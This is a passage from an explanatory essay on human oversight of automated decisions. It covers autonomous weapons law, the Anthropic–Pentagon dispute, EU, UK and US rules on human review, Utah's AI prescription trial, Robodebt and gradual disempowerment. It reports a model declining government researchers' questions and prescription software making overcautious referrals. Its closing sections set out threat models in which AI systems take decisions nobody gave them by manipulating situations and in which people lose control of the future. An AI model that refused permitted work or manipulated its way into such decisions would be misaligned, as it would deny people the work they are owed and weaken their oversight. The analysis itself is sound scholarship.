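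That is too strong. The machine in their model always does the same thing given the same answers, so an investigator with a full record could rerun it with one answer changed to see whether the result changes. This quickly becomes laborious, because ten yes-or-no answers can combine in 1,024 ways, and a person who had answered one question differently might also have answered later ones differently. Still, good records would reduce the problem. The clear responsibility in simpler designs can also mislead. Everyone knew what the Uber operator was supposed to do, which made it easy to blame her and look no further.

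They recommend that courts avoid holding the overseer solely liable under any of these designs, unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. Even then, they say, designers should answer for failing to build in safeguards against such behaviour. For involved interactions, they suggest sharing liability as in the asbestos cases. But there is no obvious equivalent of hours of exposure for dividing blame between an operator's answers and a company's software.

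### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. They don't have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire until they are more certain of a target. They don't get angry when a comrade dies, and they can combine information from many sensors. Arkin cites a US Army survey from 2006 in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them.

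When a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, a frightened soldier may shoot a father who didn't see the sign. A robot could wait until the car was much closer, because the army can replace it. If robots killed fewer civilians in such cases, people would die because the army refused to use them, and the army would have to explain to their families why it had relied on soldiers instead.

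However, the benefit in this example comes from keeping the soldier out of danger, which operating the robot from a distance would also do. To justify removing her, Arkin needs to show that the software makes better judgments than a person who isn't afraid. That is plausible for recognising a tank, but much less so for telling whether a man carrying a rifle is guarding his sheep or is about to attack. The ethical governor also depends on sensor data. If a civilian is misidentified as a fighter, it will approve an unlawful attack.

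Soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders, so a government planning an atrocity might prefer to use machines. Arkin's governor would stop a machine from carrying out such orders, but only if the government installed it and left it switched on.

### The objection from dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that it may be wrong for machines to decide whom to kill even if they make fewer mistakes than people. On this view, anyone who takes a life should understand what they are doing and be able to hold back. A machine can't do either, so it treats its victim as a target that matches a pattern.

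Critics reply that there is little dignity in how people kill each other in war. Soldiers firing artillery may never see the people they kill, and a soldier may kill out of hatred. Most people would also rather face a one-in-a-thousand risk of being killed by a machine than a one-in-a-hundred risk of being killed by a person. Banning the safer weapon to protect dignity would expose potential victims to ten times the risk for a benefit they may not want.

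The comparison with artillery is incomplete, because a gunner or commander still decides to attack a particular place. The objection is therefore stronger against a weapon that searches for people than against one that searches for radars. It can support a ban on weapons that search for people without counting against automatic defences that shoot down missiles.

### The speed argument

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that people are too slow. The Straits Times reports that software has cut the time from finding a target to hitting it from hours to minutes or even seconds. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to a Reuters report in the same newspaper, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

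The argument is convincing for defence against incoming missiles. A ship may have only seconds to shoot one down, and navies have for decades used guns that can fire automatically. These guns target missiles, and the crew decides when to switch them on. The argument is much less convincing for an attack on a building that will still be there in an hour, or for a list of people to kill over the coming week.

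Supporters of autonomous weapons often cite Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. Pilots steer many of these drones remotely, so the figure shows that drones matter but not that people should stop controlling them. Jamming is a better argument for autonomy, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot must either fail or finish the attack by itself. An army can limit the danger by having the pilot choose the target before the drone loses contact.

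Speed also makes responsibility harder to assign. If an attack takes two seconds, an officer can't judge it in time, so the people who set the weapon's limits beforehand must answer for it. They need to know how the weapon behaves, and they are less likely to know if testing was hurried. If both sides use fast systems, a false alarm could lead to an exchange of fire before either government knows.

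### The US rule on human judgement

The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. FAS reported this definition in 2012, when the policy first appeared. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that the weapons be tested realistically and that the people who use them follow the law of war.

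The rule does not require a human in the loop. When the 2023 version came out, an official said it prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. What counts as "appropriate" can depend on the weapon and the setting. That flexibility makes sense because a missile defence is very different from a drone that hunts people, but it also lets the department decide case by case how much human judgement is enough. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons the military treats as semi-autonomous can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy prevent them from doing so. The military could therefore change how these weapons work without modifying them.

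On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

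A Senate committee has tried to define the rule more exactly. Its bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). These records would help trace responsibility after a mistake. The bill also covers AI that plans attacks, but for that use it repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgement without defining it, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

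Rules also need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but officials can hardly say who will answer for a system if they don't know whether anyone will monitor it.

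### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to draft an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

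About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to sign.

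The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The arguments about responsibility and dignity are strongest against the weapons it would ban. The bans would still allow missile defence, where the speed argument is most convincing.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

In 2025 Anthropic and three other AI companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department. By early 2026 Anthropic and the department were arguing over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted permission to use it "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026)).

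On 26 February, Amodei said that the company could not "in good conscience accede". Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained the department's latest wording did almost nothing to prevent either use. The same day, a Pentagon spokesman denied wanting AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams.

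If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. US policy allows autonomous weapons, and the department writes that policy, so a promise to stay within the law would have left it free to change its mind. The department could reply that elected governments, not suppliers, should make such choices. Anthropic accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and said its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

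On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The courts then disagreed:

- In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation", as reported by Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
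- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that this law doesn't require the supplier to have bad intentions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that it does.

The appeals court relied partly on two incidents that Steptoe describes. Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had told the department that one of its possible operations would break the terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation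 Upheld*, 2026). The court still thought it significant that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

The department's fear is reasonable, since a unit under fire has no time to deal with software that refuses a command. But Arkin's case for autonomous weapons depends on machines that refuse unlawful attacks, and a military that treats every refusal as a defect is unlikely to get them. The military could distinguish limits that both sides agree on and test beforehand from refusals that surprise the unit. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Trump's June order addresses part of the problem by requiring contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

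On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

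The Pentagon and Anthropic also describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for.

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians (Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). This warning affects who would be to blame if the military used Claude in such a weapon anyway. Sparrow thought it might be unfair to blame programmers who had disclosed a weapon's limits, but a commander who had read the maker's warning could hardly call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. Unlike the objection from dignity, Anthropic's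 objection would lapse once the models became reliable enough.

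## What the law requires of human reviewers

Weapons rules mostly leave armed forces to decide how much human judgement is enough. Laws on civilian decisions are usually more exact about which decisions must involve a person. But a bank or an employer could technically comply with many of these laws by paying somebody to sign whatever the system recommends, so a law protects people only if it deals with such token review.

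| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person must be able to do | Token review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of EU data protection law | Wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Hear the individual's case and change the result | Does not count as human involvement |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | Understand, disregard, reverse or stop the system | No explicit ban, but overseers need competence, training and authority |
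| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Much the same decisions as Article 22 | Reconsider a decision after the individual objects | Involvement must be "meaningful" |
| California's 2026 employment law | Dismissals decided only by AI | Make the decision to dismiss | Depends on how strictly courts read "only" |
| State health insurance laws | Refusals of care on medical grounds | Judge the patient's medical need | Arizona requires independent medical judgement |
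| Utah's prescription trial | Renewals of listed drugs | Approve each renewal at first, and later only audit | The state reviews disagreements between doctors and the AI |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers a refused loan, for example, but not a film recommendation. Article 22 makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

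European data protection authorities saw that companies might add a human reviewer just to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. Under their 2018 guidelines, a reviewer therefore counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective remedy, because SCHUFA could deny making a decision and the lender couldn't explain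 the score.

The ruling makes it harder to present an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it, but the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank whose officers follow the score in 95% of cases may have careless officers or a very good score. Knowing what else the officers look at, and whether they depart from the score when it is wrong, would be more informative than the rate of agreement.

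Article 22 also gives companies an awkward incentive. If a reviewer is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer wholly automated, so the applicant loses the article's right to contest it. Someone refused a loan could be better off with an automated decision they can contest than with a reviewer who reads the file and misses the mistake.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. That would help an online lender, which may now struggle to show that automation is necessary when it could employ loan officers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change. They have already passed a companion proposal on the AI Act, which did not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

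### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

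Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, but people who know about the bias can still be subject to it. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act puts this duty mainly on developers, although the bias also depends on people's work setting. Developers can add on-screen warnings, but caseworkers also need enough time to read the file, which only their employer can give them.

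The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches and their errors are independent, a quarter get through, but if the same resemblances mislead both reviewers, half get through, as many as with one reviewer.

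Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, written partly in response to Article 14, proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three increasingly demanding aims for the human overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to perform better than either would alone. An organisation's staff could manage the first and be very poor at the third. Regulators who accepted evidence of training instead of results would be open to Green's objection that oversight rules assume abilities people may not have.

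These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply. She writes that some are rehiring former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. This costs more than keeping them would have, but they already know the work.

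### The UK's looser rule

Britain inherited Article 22 and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most wholly automated decisions, a change that Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained before the bill passed. They must instead let the people affected make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

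Suppose an employer's software rejects 9,000 of 10,000 job applicants without anyone reading their applications. In the EU, the employer would have to show that this was necessary, and consent is doubtful when applicants feel they can't refuse. In Britain, the employer could do this and offer a review to those who object. If 1% of those rejected object, a person reviews 90 applications. Even if she reviews those well, she won't see the other 8,910, including any from people who didn't know they could ask for a review.

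The Act moved the burden from the organisation, which had to justify automating a decision, to the individual, who has to object to it. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. That is too strong, because people still have the rights to an explanation and a challenge.

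The Act treats a decision as wholly automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations about what "meaningful" requires. In its September 2026 report on AI, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that merely having a human in the loop was "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. A reviewer who sees the recommendation before the evidence could fail that test even if she reads everything.

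Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to disagree and the practical power to act in time. The committee also asked for an AI bill, an independent regulator, and approval of high-risk systems before use. These are only recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

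### Dismissals and insurance refusals in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so states have made rules for particular decisions. California's 2026 ban covers dismissals decided only by AI. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated management, objecting that it would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

The ban clearly covers a delivery company whose software deactivates a driver without any manager seeing the case. It is less clear whether it protects a driver whose manager signs 200 dismissals in an afternoon. European regulators would say that her signature doesn't count as human review, but a Californian court that took "only" literally might accept it.

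Several states have stricter rules for health insurance. A California law in force since January 2025 prohibits AI from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a qualified clinician to make that decision. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. In Arizona, a medical director must personally review each refusal and exercise independent medical judgement.

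Lawmakers had reason to worry about token review. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. No doctor can judge a patient's needs in 1.2 seconds, so such reviews would break Arizona's rule, but somebody would have to check the times to enforce it.

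These laws require human review only for refusals, so an insurer can still approve care automatically. That is sensible where a wrong refusal may harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. However, state insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and those employers' plans cover most Americans with insurance through work.

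### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing the opposite arrangement, in which AI may approve requests by itself but must refer doubtful cases to a doctor. In January 2026, the state launched a trial in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A state office can suspend particular rules for such trials. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

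A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The agreement sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
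- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
- After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

The software can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Patients can still sue, but Utah agreed not to enforce some licensing and professional conduct rules, including against a doctor named as the prescriber who never deals with the patient.

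According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. People who run out of tablets while waiting for a doctor can be harmed. But the proposal's main evidence was that the software's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. That is little evidence of whether the software can tell when somebody should stop taking a drug she has used for years.

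Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. The software referred the other 28 to a doctor, and doctors considered about nine of those referrals overcautious. State officials told the medical licensing board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

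The 97% figure is based on a lenient standard, because one doctor's approval was enough even if the other had doubts. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might approve the same mistake. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

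The numbers are also too small to rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of finding none among 250. After all 1,250 cases in the first two phases, the chance would still be 29%. In the third phase, 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and a 5% to 10% sample would contain, on average, at most one of them. Complaints and hospital records would have to reveal the rest.

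About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving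 every renewal and that the state could cancel the trial at any time.

That answers the board's worry about the first phase but not about the later ones, which are the reason for the trial. The board's argument also has a weakness. According to Doctronic's proposal, doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the software's questions may be more thorough than the usual process. A fair comparison would follow both patients who used the software and patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

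In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions.

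The trial was still in its first phase in August, so it had not yet tested prescribing without a doctor's approval. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. If so, it would check about 100 cases, but the agreement requires 1,000. In October, the state expanded its programme to include AI support for acne treatment and recovery after childbirth, with outside evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

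Utah could get much of the benefit with less risk by letting the software issue a 30-day supply immediately and having a doctor review every case within the month. Patients wouldn't run out of tablets, but the review would come too late to stop a drug that was dangerous from the first dose.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no general right of this kind is justified. He considered four possible grounds for it:

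- Accuracy. Machines are sometimes more accurate than people, so a right to a human decision would sometimes be a right to a worse one.
- Participation and reasons. People want to be heard and to know why they lost, but many human officials offer little of either, and an automated process can allow for both.
- Individual treatment. A machine sorts people into categories, but so does a judge who relies on experience.
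- Wider harm to society. Automated decisions may burden some groups unfairly, but requiring a human decision is often a poor way to prevent that.

Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Calibration usually means that predicted risks match how often the event happens, so if a system gives 100 people a 20% risk of missing a court date, about 20 of them should miss it. Calibration can't be the whole standard, because a system that gave everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish high-risk people from low-risk ones. Huq also wants protections for privacy, due process and equal treatment, but somebody would still have to set a minimum level of accuracy.

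One reply is that a person can hear reasons that no rule foresaw. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* that individual justice means judging a case on its own merits, whereas an algorithm generalises from other cases. Suppose a benefit office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant missed hers because she was sitting with her dying father. If the form has no box for this, an automated system can't take it into account, but an official who hears it can see that the rule wasn't meant for her situation.

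Today's language models weaken this reply, because they can read her letter and recognise a good excuse. But granting an exception also changes what the rule means for the next claimant, and people have reason to want that change made by an official who answers to the public. Discretion can also be unfair, since claimants who plead well may do better than others with equally good reasons. The reply therefore supports a right to reach a person who can make exceptions, but not a requirement that a person take part in every decision.

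### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI, shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. From 2015, the government compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to find those who had been overpaid benefits. Staff had previously investigated mismatches, often by asking employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, software sent letters and calculated debts, and recipients had to prove that a debt was wrong. The number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

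Where recipients didn't supply records, the software divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads her $13,000 over the whole year, which gives $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total, even though she owes nothing.

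The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was unlawful.

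A clerk who approved each debt using the same formula would have made the same mistake, and staff had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015. Checking the payslips would have caught it. Huq's alternative could also have worked, because comparing a few hundred debts with payslips would have exposed the error within weeks. Either safeguard would have needed senior officials willing to act on bad news, but those in charge had kept the scheme running for years after their own lawyers' warning.

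## How people can lose influence without deciding to give it up

Robodebt ended after claimants challenged it in court, and a new government then set up a royal commission to investigate it. Governments respond to this kind of pressure partly because they need people's votes, taxes and work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could reduce that need in many small steps, until people had little influence over the economy, culture or the state. This could happen without anyone choosing to hand over power or any AI system seizing it.

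People could lose influence in this way and still be rich. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Depending on AI does not by itself remove that capacity, since people depend on power grids and still decide how to run them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

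### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because institutions need their work. A company has to offer wages that people will accept, and an army has to keep its soldiers loyal.
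3. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence in one area makes people lose it in others.
6. If this continues until people can't reverse it, humanity will have permanently lost control of its future.

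People can lose influence this way even if AI systems are what researchers call "aligned", meaning that they do what the people directing them intend. A tax ministry's AI system could do exactly what the ministry intended while the ministry gave taxpayers less and less attention.

The third step is the hardest to establish, because institutions also serve people for other reasons. Retired people do little taxed work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because pensioners vote. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and many of those workers are their children. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

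### A state that stops needing its workers

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $70 billion comes from taxes on wages and $10 billion from AI firms. If a tenth of workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose about $7 billion. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Taxes on wages now bring in $20 billion and AI firms pay $70 billion, so the same strike would cost the government only $2 billion. If three AI firms pay equal shares and one moves abroad, the government loses about $23 billion, so ministers now have more to fear from one firm than from a mass strike.

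Over the same 20 years, AI has also taken over much of the state's own work, in steps that each had a good reason.

| Change | Why it looks sensible | Whose pressure it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The finance ministry taxes AI firms more and wages less | Workers are earning less, and the firms can afford it | Workers who might strike or emigrate |
| Benefit offices let AI decide claims | Claimants get an answer in a day, at lower cost | Officials who might object to a cruel rule or tell a journalist about it |
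| Police replace most patrols with cameras and drones | Crime falls, and fewer officers get hurt | Officers who might refuse to break up a peaceful protest |
| Ministers have AI draft their bills | The bills contain fewer mistakes | Legislators who know the law well enough to change it |

A minister who rejected any one of these changes would have to defend slower payments or more crime, while the influence lost through that change alone would be too small to notice. The third row may matter most in a crisis. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

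Citizens in this state can still vote, so they could elect a party that promised to reverse the changes. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the areas affect one another. The AI firms could use their money to influence campaigns, and their systems might write most of the news. Voters who spend their days with AI companions might come to favour more automation, which would increase the firms' share of revenue again. But feedback can also protect people. Voters who still control the state can tax the firms and pay for independent news, which helps them keep control. The argument holds only if people lose influence faster than they can correct the losses. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear this but do not measure it.

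Their best real-world comparison is with "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil money and need little from their citizens. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and few political rights. Norway, however, was a long-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Political scientists still dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. The comparison suggests that people can have a good income without political power, and that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. It is less informative about the later rows of the table, because even oil states need human police and officials.

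### Two related accounts

Alexandr Wang of Meta, who rejected a "handover" in November 2026, had earlier co-written a paper on national security that describes how one might happen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the process "erosion of control". Companies that won't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that will. AI-run operations then move so fast that only more AI can keep up. In time, people lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would stop production that people depend on. Armies can't give up AI either, because they would lose to armies that kept it.

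Kulveit and colleagues explain mainly why institutions might stop serving people, while Hendrycks and colleagues explain why people might be unable to take decisions back. The explanation from Hendrycks and colleagues depends almost entirely on competition. If a law required every bank to have people approve its lending policy, no bank would lose customers to a domestic rival by obeying. The explanation is therefore more convincing for hostile armies, which are not subject to the same law, than for companies within one country.

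AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, written mainly by Katja Grace in 2024, starts with driving, which people may soon rarely do because AI does it better. The same could happen wherever people use judgement, whether because AI thinks better or is just cheaper or faster. AI systems would then make most decisions, including some that nobody gave them, because they could manipulate situations. People would lose control of the future, which would turn out badly by human values.

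AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that people don't generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them. A driver using a navigation app still chooses the destination, even though the app chooses every turn. Software could therefore make most decisions without controlling the future. The counterargument is weaker where people can't tell whether the software is still pursuing their goal. A voter may not notice that an economic plan served somebody else, whereas a driver would notice arriving in the wrong town.

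| Account | What it assumes about alignment | What it assumes about competition | Hardest step to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI systems may obey the institutions that run them, but the institutions drift away from people | Institutions gain by replacing people | Votes and laws can't make up for lost bargaining power |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI systems need not seek power | Companies and armies that hold back lose | No law or treaty can hold all the competitors back |
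| AI Impacts | Some systems take decisions nobody gave them, and their aims differ from people's | Decisions go to whoever makes them best | Making most decisions amounts to controlling the future |

### Whether AI advisers would give a warning

If AI systems are honest and do what their users want, a president could ask one whether her policies will eventually leave her powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that powerful people would ask, listen and change course. Only a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, so they should be able to coordinate. The notes' explicit guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

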